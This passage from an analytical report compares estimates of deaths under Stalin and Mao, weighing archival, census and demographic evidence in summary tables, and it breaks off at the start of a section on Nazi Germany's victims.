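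Rummel, in *61,911,000 Victims*, used the same kind of multiplication with larger numbers. For the war years, he assumed that the camps held 9 to 12.3 million people and that 10% to 28% died each year, which gave him 6 million to nearly 18 million deaths. His total of 61.9 million deaths, with a range of 28.3 to 126.9 million, covers 1917 to 1987 and includes 7.1 million foreigners. He attributed about 43 million of these deaths to Stalin.

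The camp figures are the weakest part of this total. In *20th Century Democide*, Rummel writes that the camp system probably killed almost 40 million people in some 70 years. But according to *Soviet Repression Statistics* (Ellman 2002), Soviet authorities sentenced less than half that many people, 17 or 18 million, to detention between 1930 and 1956, when the Gulag, the central camp administration, existed.

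### What the secret police files changed

*Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) contains the first detailed figures published from the files of the Gulag and the NKVD, the ministry that ran both the secret police and the camps. It compares these figures with earlier estimates, including Conquest's.

| | Conquest's estimate | Secret police files |
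|---|---|---|
| Arrests, 1937–38 | 7–8 million | about 2.5 million |
| People in prisons and camps, 1938 | about 8 million | 2.0 million |
| People in camps, 1952 | 12 million | 2.5 million |
| Deaths in camps, 1937–38 | 2 million | 160,084 |
| Executions, 1937–38 | 1 million | 681,692 |

Conquest estimated about one and a half times as many executions as are documented, and more than twelve times as many camp deaths. Witnesses had given him a fair idea of how many people the police shot, but they could not tell him how many prisoners were held in camps spread across thousands of miles.

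To test whether the police had falsified their own files, Getty and colleagues checked them against records that other officials kept for other purposes. The finance ministry's papers, the Gulag's economic plans and the censuses of 1937 and 1939 all imply a prisoner population of about the same size.

In a March 1947 report, the interior minister asked for 100,000 people to cover *ubyl'* in the camps. Ellman shows that the word meant any decrease in numbers. In 1953 *ubyl'* came to 1.6 million, including 1.2 million prisoners released under an amnesty. Stalin's biographer Dmitri Volkogonov had taken the word to mean deaths, so Conquest concluded that 100,000 prisoners had died in three months and thought the report was proof of falsification.

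Conquest (1997), in *Victims of Stalinism*, pointed out that the files also showed 14 million people entering the camps and another 4 to 5 million entering the labour colonies, which were meant for shorter sentences. Ellman agrees that these numbers are enormous and close to some of the old high estimates of how many people the Stalinist courts and police had sentenced. Turnover was high, so a system that held about 2 million people at once could take in many times that number over twenty years. But Conquest had estimated deaths by multiplying an annual death rate by the number of people in the camps at one time, and his figure for that number was wrong.

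Gulag Online's *The scale of Soviet political terror* describes a further problem with arrest totals. The reports count cases rather than people, and the police arrested some priests and members of the old political parties four or five times. This inflates the number of victims but not the number of executions.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from counting different deaths. Rosefielde (1997) estimates that Stalin killed at least 5.2 million people between 1927 and 1938, and probably about 10 million. He presents this as a refutation of Getty and colleagues' maximum of 2 million. But that maximum covers executions and deaths in custody or exile in the 1930s and expressly excludes people who starved in the famine, so both figures could be right.

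### Executions and the quotas of Order 00447

The KGB reported 786,098 death sentences for political crimes for 1930 to 1953. The great majority date from the Great Terror of 1937–38, when the police shot 681,692 people, compared with 1,118 in 1936.

More than half of these executions came from a single campaign. NKVD Order 00447 of July 1937 set each region quotas of people to shoot and to send to the camps, drawn from former kulaks (better-off peasants), criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements". The first quotas allowed more than 70,000 executions, but regional police chiefs asked for larger ones and Moscow usually agreed. By the time the campaign ended in November 1938, three-man boards called troikas had condemned about 387,000 people to death under the order.

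The evidence here suggests that officers under-reported shootings, even though quotas can encourage over-reporting. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk found that police in Turkmenistan had shot about 25% more people than Moscow authorised. The American Historical Association's *Archives and Research* describes how historians identified 20,765 victims at Butovo, an execution site near Moscow, using 18 bound volumes of death lists from August 1937 to October 1938.

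Other campaigns targeted people by nationality, which left some minorities overrepresented in the camps. According to Getty and colleagues, by early 1939 the strict camps held 3.7% of all Latvians in the Soviet Union and 2.7% of all Poles, compared with 0.84% of Russians.

The police totals also omit the massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn in 1940, other killings in territories the Soviet Union had annexed, and the mass shooting of soldiers accused of desertion in 1941. A justice ministry report adds about 256,000 people whom ordinary courts sentenced to death between 1940 and mid-1955. Ellman thinks most of them were sentenced for political or military offences. He estimates that about a million people were shot for political reasons from 1921 onwards.

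A plausible range for executions in 1929–1953 is therefore 0.8 to 1.2 million. The low figure is the KGB's count, unadjusted. The high figure combines Ellman's highest scenario for 1937–38, in which the police shot 850,000 people, with about 100,000 political executions from other years and all 256,000 court sentences.

### Camps, colonies and the prisoners released to die

The Gulag's medical department recorded 1.61 million deaths in the camps and colonies from 1930 to 1956, while its accounting department recorded 1.74 million. About a million prisoners died during the Second World War, when food was shortest. Getty and colleagues found another 86,582 deaths in prisons between 1939 and 1951, though data for one year are missing.

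These records omit people who left the camps alive but soon died of what had happened to them there. A camp commander had good reason to release a dying prisoner, who ate food, needed guards and did no work. If the man died outside, the camp's death rate also looked better. Ellman traces the orders that allowed this:

- In October 1930, the secret police set up a procedure for releasing old, disabled and very ill prisoners. They cancelled it in January 1934 and brought it back that November.
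- In June 1939, a decree banned early release.
- In 1942, new directives let camps free prisoners with incurable conditions. The list included two bureaucratic terms for starvation.
- In April 1943, the head of the Gulag forbade camps to include the deaths of released prisoners in their mortality statistics.

Historians agree that the Gulag released dying prisoners, which kept their deaths out of camp records, but they disagree about how many deaths this hid. In *Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag* (2017), Golfo Alexopoulos argues that it hid millions, and that the camps killed at least six million people. In a review of the book, Jeffrey Hardy replied that her evidence was indirect and that she had misread some of it. Mikhail Nakonechnyi, who studied medical releases in the archives, accepts that they concealed deaths, but fewer than Alexopoulos proposes.

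Ellman's evidence from 2002 also makes a toll of six million hard to accept. The release of sick prisoners varied so much that one year's rate cannot represent the whole period. In the first three months of 1940, when early release was banned, only three of the 54,000 prisoners who left the Gulag did so because of illness. In 1946, the interior ministry told Stalin that more than 100,000 prisoners unfit for any work had accumulated in the camps during the war, and he agreed to release the incurable ones. If the toll was six million, the records omit over four million deaths, more than forty times the number of prisoners in that wartime backlog.

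Estimates of the death toll of the 1937–38 terror depend heavily on how many released prisoners are assumed to have died soon afterwards. The Gulag freed 644,000 people in those two years. If all of them had died by the end of 1938, the terror would have killed up to 1.7 million people, including executions and deaths in detention. If a quarter had died, the figure would be 1.2 million. Ellman thinks 1.2 million is an upper limit, because many of those released were fit enough for the police to want them back in the labour force. He estimates 950,000 to 1.2 million deaths.

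A reasonable low estimate of deaths in detention for the whole period is 1.6 million, and a reasonable central estimate is 1.8 million, including deaths in prisons. A high estimate of 2.5 million includes two further groups. The first is the more than 200,000 prisoners who escaped between 1934 and 1940 and never reappear in the records, some of whom probably died. The second is an assumed 500,000 people who died soon after release, about one in ten of the 5.4 million released from the Gulag between 1934 and 1952.

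### Deportations of peasants and nationalities

The Soviet government deported about six million people between 1930 and 1952. In 1930 and 1931, it sent 1.8 million peasants whom it classed as kulaks to remote "special settlements". Later deportations mostly targeted nationalities. In the autumn of 1937, the police deported the entire Korean population of the Soviet Far East, about 172,000 people. During the war they also deported the entire Crimean Tatar population, 17% of whom died before the end of 1945.

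Deaths in the first two years of the peasant deportations are the worst documented. By January 1932, only 1.3 million of the 1.8 million deported peasants were still in their settlements. Most of the missing had escaped, but nobody knows how many had died. Officials kept better records from 1932. Between then and 1940, 389,521 peasants died in the settlements, and about half a million deportees of all kinds died between 1940 and 1952. These figures exclude many people who died on the trains. Ellman estimates 1 to 1.5 million deaths in all.

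In *The Scale and Nature of German and Soviet Repression and Mass Killings*, Wheatcroft (1996) calls the executions murder but compares the deaths of prisoners and deportees to manslaughter, because the state failed to provide for people it had imprisoned or deported. He estimates that about one million people were executed and about two million died as prisoners or deportees.

### The famines of 1931–33 and 1946–47

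Famine killed more people under Stalin than executions, camps and deportations combined. In 1931 and 1932, poor harvests followed the upheaval of collectivisation, while the state kept taking grain from the farms to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery.

Estimates of the famine's death toll across the Soviet Union differ by several million. *The Years of Hunger* (Davies and Wheatcroft, 2004) puts it at 5.5 to 6.5 million. Ukrainian demographers more recently estimated 8.7 million for 1932–34, according to the Kyiv Post's *Demographers say almost 4 million Ukrainians killed Holodomor 1932 1933*.

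The estimate for Ukraine is more detailed. *Demography of a man-made human catastrophe* (Rudnytskyi, Levchuk et al., 2015) calculates losses by age and sex, separately for towns and villages, and finds 3.9 million excess deaths and 0.6 million lost births, a total of 4.5 million. About 3.6 million of the deaths were in the countryside, where they amounted to some 16% of the population. Euromaidan Press (2017) reports that the demographers see no justification for the figures of seven, ten or even twelve million deaths in Ukraine that still circulate.

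Kazakhstan lost 22.4% of its people, or some 1.3 million out of about 6 million, compared with 13.3% in Ukraine. Many of the victims were nomadic herders who lost their animals when officials forced them to settle on collective farms.

Migration makes the Kazakh death toll easy to overstate. About a million people fled the republic between 1931 and 1933, of whom only around 400,000 came back and 200,000 left the Soviet Union. A census comparison that ignored the refugees would therefore count 600,000 too many deaths in Kazakhstan and 200,000 too many in the Soviet Union as a whole.

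The famine of 1946–47 followed a drought and the destruction of the war. It is less well known, partly because officials avoided the word. A report on Moldova in 1948, for example, called starvation "alimentary dystrophy". *The 1947 Soviet Famine and the Entitlement Approach to Famines* (2000) estimates 1 to 1.5 million excess deaths.

### Whether Stalin meant the famine to kill Ukrainians

In *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986), Conquest argued that Stalin caused the famine by setting grain quotas far too high, and that Stalin's only conceivable defence would be that he did not know people were starving.

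Davies and Wheatcroft also blame Stalin's policies, but conclude that he neither expected nor wanted the famine. Their position is closer to Conquest's than it looks, because Conquest later wrote to them that he did not believe Stalin had inflicted the famine on purpose. He thought Stalin could have prevented it once it was imminent, but chose to put other Soviet interests first.

Anne Applebaum, in *Red Famine* (2017), focuses on decisions made in autumn 1932 that applied especially to Ukraine. The authorities blacklisted villages that missed their quotas and cut off their supplies, searched homes for food, and stopped peasants from leaving the republic. At the same time, they arrested Ukrainian communists and intellectuals. Applebaum thinks this fits Lemkin's original idea of genocide, though she doubts that it meets the Genocide Convention's definition as courts now interpret it.

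Ellman raised several objections to the charge of deliberate killing. In July 1932, Stalin's officials told him that the harvest was average and much better than the year before. The state took less grain in 1932–33 than in any other farming year of the decade, which suggests that the poor harvest was an important cause. A plan to kill Ukrainians would not explain the deaths of Kazakhs and Russians. In 2002, Ellman thought it more likely that Stalin did not care how many people died. He changed his mind in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited* (2007), which argues that Stalin also used starvation as a weapon against peasants he considered enemies.

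The government's actions in the months after July matter more than what Stalin believed that month. *Famine, 1931-1933*, a page on the Soviet repression site The Dmitriev Affair, states that the government exported 1.8 million tonnes of grain while people starved and held over three million tonnes in reserve in 1933. At half a kilogram a day, the exports alone would have fed almost 10 million people for a year. The government released about 500,000 tonnes as food and seed between February and July 1933, far less than it had available.

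The best statistical evidence on Ukraine comes from Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025. The economists examined whether death rates were higher where ethnic Ukrainians had made up more of the population before the famine. They compared provinces with one another and districts within the same province, holding constant grain production per head, urbanisation and other factors.

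Mortality in 1933 was higher where Ukrainians made up a larger share of the population. The same pattern appeared outside Ukraine, so the republic's own officials and conditions cannot fully explain it. Mortality had no relation to how much food a region produced, and Ukraine had grown enough in 1932 to avoid famine. The government planned to take, and took, a larger share of the grain from areas with more Ukrainians, and restrictions on leaving raised the death toll.

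In the 2021 version of the study, Markevich and colleagues attribute up to 92% of famine deaths in Ukraine, and 77% of those in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus together, to anti-Ukrainian bias in Soviet policy. About half of the effect of this bias came from the central plans for taking grain.

These results weaken Ellman's argument about procurement. The state may have taken less grain than usual from the country as a whole and still have taken too much from Ukrainians. But the results don't show that Stalin wanted Ukrainians to die. Planners could have produced the same pattern by pressing Ukrainian villages harder because they expected more resistance there. The 77% figure also excludes Kazakhstan, where the death rate was highest.

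The narrower question of democide can be answered without settling this. In Conquest's later view, Stalin knew and put other interests first, which is enough to meet Rummel's standard of knowing recklessness. Genocide requires more, and the evidence for that remains disputed.

### Low, central and high totals

The table adds up the estimates for 1929–1953. For the famine of 1931–33, it uses the bottom of Davies and Wheatcroft's range, the demographers' 8.7 million, and roughly their midpoint.

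| Deaths in millions | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Prisons, camps and colonies | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Deportations | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Famine of 1931–33 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Famine of 1946–47 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| **Direct killing** | **0.8** | **1.0** | **1.2** |
| **Direct killing plus camps and deportations** | **3.4** | **4.0** | **5.2** |
| **Direct killing plus camps, deportations and famine** | **9.5** | **12.0** | **15.0** |

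The last row is rounded down to the nearest half million because some deportees who starved in 1932–33 appear in two of the rows above. The table leaves out deaths from the Second World War, including those of Soviet prisoners of war in German hands.

Ellman gives a lower total of 3 to 3.5 million for executions, camps and deportations, mainly because he counts only political prisoners among the camp deaths. The table also includes ordinary criminals, because they too died in the state's custody. Using Alexopoulos's figure of 6 million camp deaths would add about 4 million to the central values in the last two rows.

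Censuses provide a rough check. Wheatcroft and Davies estimated about 10 million excess deaths from all causes between 1926 and 1939. This is compatible with the table's central estimates for the famine of 1931–33 and the repression of the 1930s, which total about 9 million. Conquest's 16 to 18 million for the same years is too high to fit, unless the censuses were much further off than most specialists believe.

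*Who was worse, Hitler or Stalin?*, in the New York Review of Books, gives another estimate of about six million civilians "deliberately killed" under Stalin. Only about a million of them can have been shot, so most of the rest must have starved in a famine that the article treats as deliberate.

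## China under Mao

Most of the people who died because of Mao's policies starved in the famine of 1958 to 1962, which was at its worst in early 1960. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) reports that specialist demographers had put the toll at 18 to 32.5 million. The historian Frank Dikötter puts it at 45 million or more, and a few Chinese academics put it below 5 million. Executions, beatings and labour camps killed several million more people between 1949 and 1976, but outside researchers have never had central police files like those that settled much of the argument about Stalin's death toll.

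### How demographers found the missing deaths

Peng (1987), in *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces*, gives China's official death rate, which was based on death registers, as 10.8 per 1,000 in 1957 and 25.4 in 1960. But registrars had missed many deaths, and nobody could tell how many until 1982, when China took its first highly reliable census. That year, interviewers in a separate survey of one person in every thousand also asked women aged up to 67 about the children they had borne.

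The survey supplied the missing births, so demographers could calculate the deaths between the 1953 and 1964 censuses by subtracting population growth from births, as there was almost no migration. They could then compare the result with the registers to see how many deaths the registrars had missed. Peng cites an estimate that registrars recorded about 85% of births and 64% of deaths in 1958–62.

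In 1984, the American demographer Ansley Coale raised his estimate of famine deaths from 16.5 million to 27 million. Ashton, Hill, Piazza and colleagues (1984) estimated almost 30 million in *Famine in China, 1958-61*.

Peng worked from provincial registers instead. He had usable figures for 14 provinces, which recorded 14.2 million more deaths than expected at 1956–57 death rates. More than half of these, 7.5 million, were in Sichuan. The 14 provinces held 61% of the population, so he scaled the figure up to 23 million for the whole country. Peng says this also allows for a decline of about 10% in registration during the famine, but dividing 14.2 million by 0.61 already gives 23.3 million without any correction. He calls the estimate very rough.

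Estimates of excess deaths based on the official death rates depend heavily on how they treat under-registration. Summed over 1958–61, the official annual rates exceed the 1956–57 average of 11.1 per 1,000 by 21.8 per 1,000. The table applies this total to a population of about 660 million.

| Treatment of the official death rates (calculated here) | Excess deaths, 1958–61 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Famine years and baseline both left as recorded | 14.4 |
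| Both corrected for registers that missed 36% of deaths | 22.5 |
| Famine years corrected, baseline left as recorded | 39.0 |

The second row would be right if registrars had always missed a third of deaths, and the last row only if they had missed none before the famine and then began to miss a third. The true figure is probably between the two, as are most of the demographers' estimates.

### Why the estimates run from 4 million to 45 million

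The historian Cao Shuji estimated 32.5 million famine deaths using figures for about 1,050 counties from local gazetteers, the official histories that counties compile about themselves. Losses were worst in Anhui, where 18% of the population died. Gazetteers give much more local detail than provincial registers, but they also miss many deaths because their compilers depended on records that officials had kept during the famine.

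Yang Jisheng, a journalist at the state news agency Xinhua, used his position to get into provincial archives and spent over a decade researching *Tombstone*. He estimates 36 million deaths, drawing on Cao and two other Chinese researchers. He adds 40 million births that did not happen, for a total population loss of 76 million. Rummel's total for Chinese democide is almost the same, but more than half of Yang's total is missing births. In a review of the book, *Great Leap, Great Famine*, Ó Gráda (2013) argued that the fertility survey supports a toll perhaps ten million lower than Yang's.

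The economist Mao Yushi also estimated 36 million deaths, by fitting a curve to the official population series and measuring how far the 1961 population fell below it. This gives Yang's figure only limited support, because Mao Yushi attributes 16 million of the shortfall to missing births, less than half of Yang's 40 million. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he acknowledges that others may doubt his number and that the government statistics bureau is the only source for such data.

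Dikötter's *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) draws on public security reports and on secret reports that party committees collected in the last months of the Leap, according to E-International Relations. Where he could compare these reports with the gazetteers, the reports recorded more deaths. According to Ó Gráda, Dikötter therefore added 50% to Cao's 32.5 million. That would give nearly 49 million, and Dikötter gives the toll as at least 45 million.

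Ó Gráda's main objection is to Dikötter's baseline, which assumes that 10 people per 1,000 would have died each year in normal times. Ó Gráda thinks the rate was about 25 per 1,000 just after the revolution, and finds it implausible that the Communists reduced it to 10 in less than a decade. If they had, they would have saved over 30 million lives before the famine began. Each additional death per 1,000 in the baseline lowers a four-year toll by about 2.6 million, so a baseline of 15 would reduce Dikötter's toll of 45 million to about 32 million. Dikötter's rate is close to the official one for 1957, but he compares this uncorrected baseline with a count of famine deaths that he has corrected upwards.

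The historian Anthony Garnaut says that Dikötter's sampling falls short of good academic practice, and the sociologist Andrew Walder says that population data by age do not support so high a toll. Dikötter defends his approach by saying that demographers have "tinkered with this or that variable" in official data that are inconsistent, miss births and deaths, and leave out the armed forces. The complaint is fair, but his own total starts from Cao's, which has some of the same faults. In the London Review of Books, the political scientist James C. Scott gives a range of 30 to 45 million deaths, with 30 million as the cautious figure.

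At the other extreme, the mathematician Sun Jingxian (2016) estimates 3.66 million excess deaths. He argues that most of the missing people had only moved. By his account, about 30 million peasants went to the cities between 1956 and 1959, and some 12 million of them were counted twice because they also stayed on their village registers. When the government sent people back to the countryside in 1961–63, about 13.5 million left the urban register without joining a rural one. The recorded population therefore fell by roughly 25 million without any deaths. Sun also thinks that 6.75 million of the deaths officials registered during the famine had happened in earlier years.

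Sun is right that registrars missed deaths before 1958, and Ó Gráda's argument about the baseline depends on the same fact. But Sun's explanation cannot account for the deaths that registrars recorded in Sichuan, where the 7.5 million excess deaths are twice his toll for all of China and more than the whole national backlog he proposes. The 1990 census is further evidence against him. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found fewer survivors born in 1954–58 than the trend in births predicts. These people were already alive when the famine began, so falling births cannot explain the shortfall, and moving from a city to a village would not remove anyone from a national census.

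| Estimate | Deaths (millions) | What mainly produces the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 3.7 | Treats most of the fall in registered population as unrecorded migration |
| Peng | 23 | Registered deaths in 14 provinces, scaled up by population |
| Coale | 27 | Censuses and the fertility survey |
| Ashton and colleagues | 30 | Censuses and the fertility survey, with a larger correction for missed deaths |
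| Cao | 32.5 | County gazetteers |
| Yang | 36 | Archives, combined with Cao's and other estimates |
| Dikötter | 45 or more | Cao's figure raised to match archival reports, with a baseline of 10 per 1,000 |

### How the famine happened

When Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in the spring of 1958, the government forced peasants into communes and took millions of them off the land to mine coal, smelt iron in backyard furnaces and work in city factories. Peng reports that the number of farm workers per industrial worker fell from 13.8 in 1957 to 3.5 a year later.

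False harvest reports made the shortage of labour worse. At one point the provinces claimed 500 million tonnes of grain for 1958, when the real harvest was about 200 million, and the leaders in Beijing responded by telling farmers to plant less. In 1959 the area under grain shrank by 14%, which Peng calculates would have reduced the harvest by 26 million tonnes even if yields had not fallen. Grain output was 12% below the 1956–57 level that year and about a quarter below it in 1960 and 1961.

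The government blamed the weather, but Peng shows that weather cannot explain the first bad year. Natural disasters damaged the same share of farmland in 1959 as in 1956–57, and the yield per hectare rose. Drought and floods were much worse in 1960 and 1961, but by then hungry peasants had eaten their seed grain and were too weak to work the fields properly. A campaign to exterminate sparrows, which eat insects as well as grain, did further damage. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank et al., 2025) attributes nearly two million deaths to the campaign.

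In 1959 China produced 25 million tonnes less grain than in 1957, but the state collected 19.3 million tonnes more. Most of it went to the cities, where residents had fixed rations. In Anhui, according to Cao's figures, cited by Ó Gráda, the urban death rate rose 3.6-fold while the rural rate rose almost eightfold.

The government also continued to export grain in exchange for machinery and held 30 million tonnes in reserve. Exports were only about 2% of production, but on the 1959 harvest that comes to 3.4 million tonnes, enough to feed more than 18 million people for a year at half a kilogram a day. The reserves would have fed far more.

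Peasants had no reserves because the communes had banned private stores of grain and officials searched homes for hidden food. Everyone ate in communal kitchens, which served generous meals at first but later ran out of food, in many places in early 1960. Some economists blame the kitchens for waste, but their more lasting effect was to take control of food away from families. The government also stopped families from leaving to look for food elsewhere.

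Anyone who reported hunger risked punishment. When the defence minister, Marshal Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in July 1959, Mao removed him and began a campaign against "right deviationists". Zhang Kaifan, a deputy governor of Anhui, lost his post after he took up reports of famine there. In Xinyang, a district of Henan, the post office confiscated 1,200 letters begging for help. Leaders in neighbouring Jiangxi, which borders Anhui, quietly avoided carrying out much of the Leap, and far fewer people died there.

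The government began to respond systematically to the famine in the summer of 1960. It sent workers back to their villages, let families cook for themselves again and tolerated some black-market trade. The famine ended only after the government shipped large amounts of grain to the countryside in 1961 and began to import more grain than it exported.

### Meng, Qian and Yared on inflexible procurement

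Meng and colleagues argue that a bad harvest and heavy procurement do not fully explain the famine. The economists took official grain figures for 19 provinces, subtracted the grain the state had collected and divided the rest among the rural population. In 1959 this left an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that the population needed an average of 804 calories a day to survive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development. If the grain figures are roughly right, the countryside as a whole had enough to eat, and people starved because some places had far too little.

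During the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per head, a relationship that did not exist in normal years. Because officials had exaggerated harvests, Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with production estimated from weather, soil and other data that nobody had a reason to falsify. They found the same pattern, and found it again when they compared counties, using the number of survivors in each birth year in the 1990 census to measure the famine's severity.

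One explanation for the famine is that the state set each region's quota in advance from past harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust the quota when the harvest failed. An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a 20% fall in harvests everywhere.

| Kilograms of grain per person (invented figures) | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
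| Quota fixed in advance | 180 | 30 |
| Actual harvest | 320 | 200 |
| Left to eat | 140 | 170 |

The quotas would have left both regions with 220 kilograms in a normal year. After the bad harvest, the productive region has less food than the poor one, even though it grew 60% more.

Meng and colleagues tested this by calculating the gap between the harvest planners would have expected and each province's actual harvest. Mortality was higher where the gap was larger throughout the 1950s and 1960s, including in years without a famine. They estimate that the procurement system accounts for 32% to 43% of famine deaths. They also cite a study by James Kung and Shuo Chen that attributes about 16% to the radicalism of provincial leaders, who took more grain to advance their careers.

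Ó Gráda is less convinced that there was enough food. He warns that official output figures may be exaggerated and include the weight of the husks, which would have left planners a much smaller margin for error. He also finds that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and where harvests fell furthest. The link to harvests fits the procurement explanation, but the link to poverty is harder to reconcile with it. Some provinces fit neither pattern well. Heilongjiang grew the most grain per head and had very few excess deaths, while Gansu, another large producer, lost many people.

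### Whether the famine deaths were killings

If fixed quotas and false reports explain most of the famine, it looks more like a catastrophic failure of planning than a massacre. Ó Gráda adds that China was one of the world's poorest countries in 1957, perhaps the poorest, and that the same mistakes would have caused far fewer deaths in a richer country. He thinks Dikötter's own narrative can plausibly be read as showing that the leaders were slow to grasp how bad the famine was. Dikötter does not go as far as the biographers Chang and Halliday, who claim that Mao knowingly let millions starve.

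The timing counts against this defence. In April 1959 Mao circulated a report that about 25 million people in 15 provinces were short of food. When Marshal Peng criticised the Leap in July, Mao punished him. The state collected the most grain that autumn, and deaths peaked the following winter and spring. Mao may not have known how many would die, but he knew there was hunger. His ignorance of the rest is a weak excuse, because he had made it dangerous for anyone to tell him more.

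Many peasants in 1960 also resembled the captive girl in Rummel's example, because they depended on officials for food and could not leave. The comparison applies better to the local officials who ran the kitchens and could see people dying than to the leaders in Beijing, who could not watch each village closely.

Historians disagree about whether Mao's own words show that he intended people to starve. Dikötter quotes him telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Garnaut replies that Mao was speaking figuratively about cutting the number of industrial projects. According to Mirsky's review of Yang's *Tombstone*, China's president, Liu Shaoqi, warned Mao in 1962 that history would record the part they had both played in starving so many people. The warning shows that Liu accepted responsibility, but not what either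 man had intended in 1959.

Most of the famine deaths came after the autumn of 1959, and the evidence supports a charge of knowing recklessness against Mao for them. The evidence is weaker for the first year of the famine, and there is little evidence that he wanted peasants to die.

Some of the victims were killed directly. Dikötter estimates that militias and officials beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death during the Leap, including 67,000 clubbed to death by militias in Xinyang. He also attributes at least 3 million deaths to the camps and more than a million to suicide. Ó Gráda considers the evidence of terror compelling, but calls these totals weakly supported guesses. For example, Dikötter reached 0.7 million deaths from hunger and disease in one type of labour camp by assuming that two-fifths of the inmates died, and the number of inmates was also a guess.

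Any estimate based on censuses already includes these people, so adding 2.5 million beatings to 30 million excess deaths would count the victims twice.

### Land reform and the campaign against counter-revolutionaries

The Communists began redistributing land before 1949 in the areas they controlled, and extended the policy to the rest of the country after they took power. Party work teams organised meetings at which villagers accused landlords, who were often beaten or shot afterwards. Nobody kept a national count. In *The Tragedy of Liberation* (2013), Dikötter estimates 1.5 to 2 million deaths for 1947–52, and other historians have suggested about one million.

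The campaign to suppress counter-revolutionaries began in late 1950 and is better documented. It targeted former Nationalist officials, members of secret societies, bandits and alleged spies. As in Stalin's Order 00447, the leadership set a quota. Mao proposed executing about one person per 1,000, and fewer in the cities. In 1954 the deputy minister of public security reported that the authorities had executed 712,000 people, or about 1.3 per 1,000. The historian Yang Kuisong, who describes these documents in *Reconsidering the Campaign to Suppress Counterrevolutionaries* (2008), thinks the real number may have been much higher, because local officials executed people without reporting it.

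Rummel estimates 8.4 million deaths for 1949–53. That is over three times most other estimates of the two campaigns' combined toll, though his figure also includes camp deaths and many other deaths outside the campaigns.

### The Cultural Revolution

In 1966 Mao began the Cultural Revolution by calling on students and workers to attack officials and teachers whom he accused of betraying socialism. Student militants known as Red Guards humiliated and beat their victims in public, and they appear in the best-known images of the period. Most of the killing came later, and agents of the state did most of it.

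*The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside* (2003), by Andrew Walder and Yang Su, estimates that 750,000 to 1.5 million people died in rural China as a result of the Cultural Revolution and that a similar number suffered permanent injuries. The estimate is based on the published annals of 1,520 counties. Some annals give detailed numbers of dead, while others cover the whole period in a few lines, so Walder and Su treated the reported deaths as incomplete and scaled them up under different assumptions about what the editors had left out. The great majority of the casualties date from 1968 to 1971, when new local governments, usually under military control, were hunting for supposed enemies.

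In *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (2014), Walder extended the work to 2,213 counties and cities and estimated 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths. The authorities killed far more people when they restored order than rebel factions did in fighting each other. Some of those who died in the fighting were armed and would not count as victims of democide, but excluding them would not change the total much. Rummel's estimate of 7.7 million for 1964–75 is almost five times Walder's upper estimate, and again includes deaths in camps.

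### Low, central and high totals

The table covers 1949–1976, but its land reform figures include some killings from before October 1949. For the famine, it starts with low, central and high estimates of 18, 30 and 45 million excess deaths from all causes, then subtracts deaths from violence or in camps. The central estimate comes from Ashton and colleagues, and Judith Banister's 1987 reconstruction matches it. Both relied on the same censuses and survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be.

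| Deaths in millions | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land reform | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Campaign against counter-revolutionaries | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Beatings and torture during the famine | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Cultural Revolution | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Camps, 1958–62 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Camps, other years | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Hunger and other famine deaths | 16.8 | 26.5 | 39.5 |
| **Direct killing** | **3.3** | **5.6** | **7.5** |
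| **Direct killing plus camps and deportations** | **4.8** | **8.7** | **12.4** |
| **Direct killing plus camps, deportations and famine** | **22** | **35** | **52** |

Several of these figures rest on assumptions. The high figure for counter-revolutionaries is double the official count of executions. The central figure for beatings is based on Dikötter's proportion, 2.5 million out of 45 million deaths, applied to a famine death toll of 30 million. The low figure is based on the assumption that such violence was much rarer outside the worst districts. The camp figures are the least reliable. For the years outside the famine, they are based on an assumed 1.75 million prisoners, the number implied by Dikötter's calculation, and assumed annual death rates of 2%, 3.5% and 5%.

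Using Sun's estimate of the famine reduces the low total from 22 million to about 7 million. Using Dikötter's famine figure instead of Ashton and colleagues' changes the total by 15 million, which is more than all the direct killing and camp deaths in the high column.

Rummel estimates 34.4 million deaths for 1949–75, excluding the famine, which is about four times this report's central estimate for direct killing and camps. He attributes 10.7 million of these deaths to 1959–63. Adding the 38 million famine deaths he later included brings his total for in and around the famine years to almost 49 million, more than Dikötter's minimum for deaths from all causes. Researchers have not yet checked his Chinese camp figures against archives, as they did his figures for Stalin's camps.

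## Nazi Germany

The armies that defeated Germany in 1945 captured many of its files, so historians know far more about the Nazi killings than about Mao's. Hitler's government and its allies killed about six million Jews and at least as many other people, nearly all of them during the Second World War. Most died by gassing, shooting or starvation. Historians disagree most about how many Polish and Soviet civilians were murdered, because it is hard to separate murders from other wartime deaths.

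### The records behind the six million

In *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?*, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum divides the Jewish victims by how and where they died.

| Manner or place of death | Jewish victims |
|---|---|
| Killing centres | about 2.7 million |
| – Auschwitz | about 1,000,000 |
| – Treblinka | about 925,000 |
| – Belzec | about 435,000 |
| – Sobibor | at least 167,000 |
| – Chełmno | at least 152,000 |
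| Mass shootings and related massacres | about 2 million |
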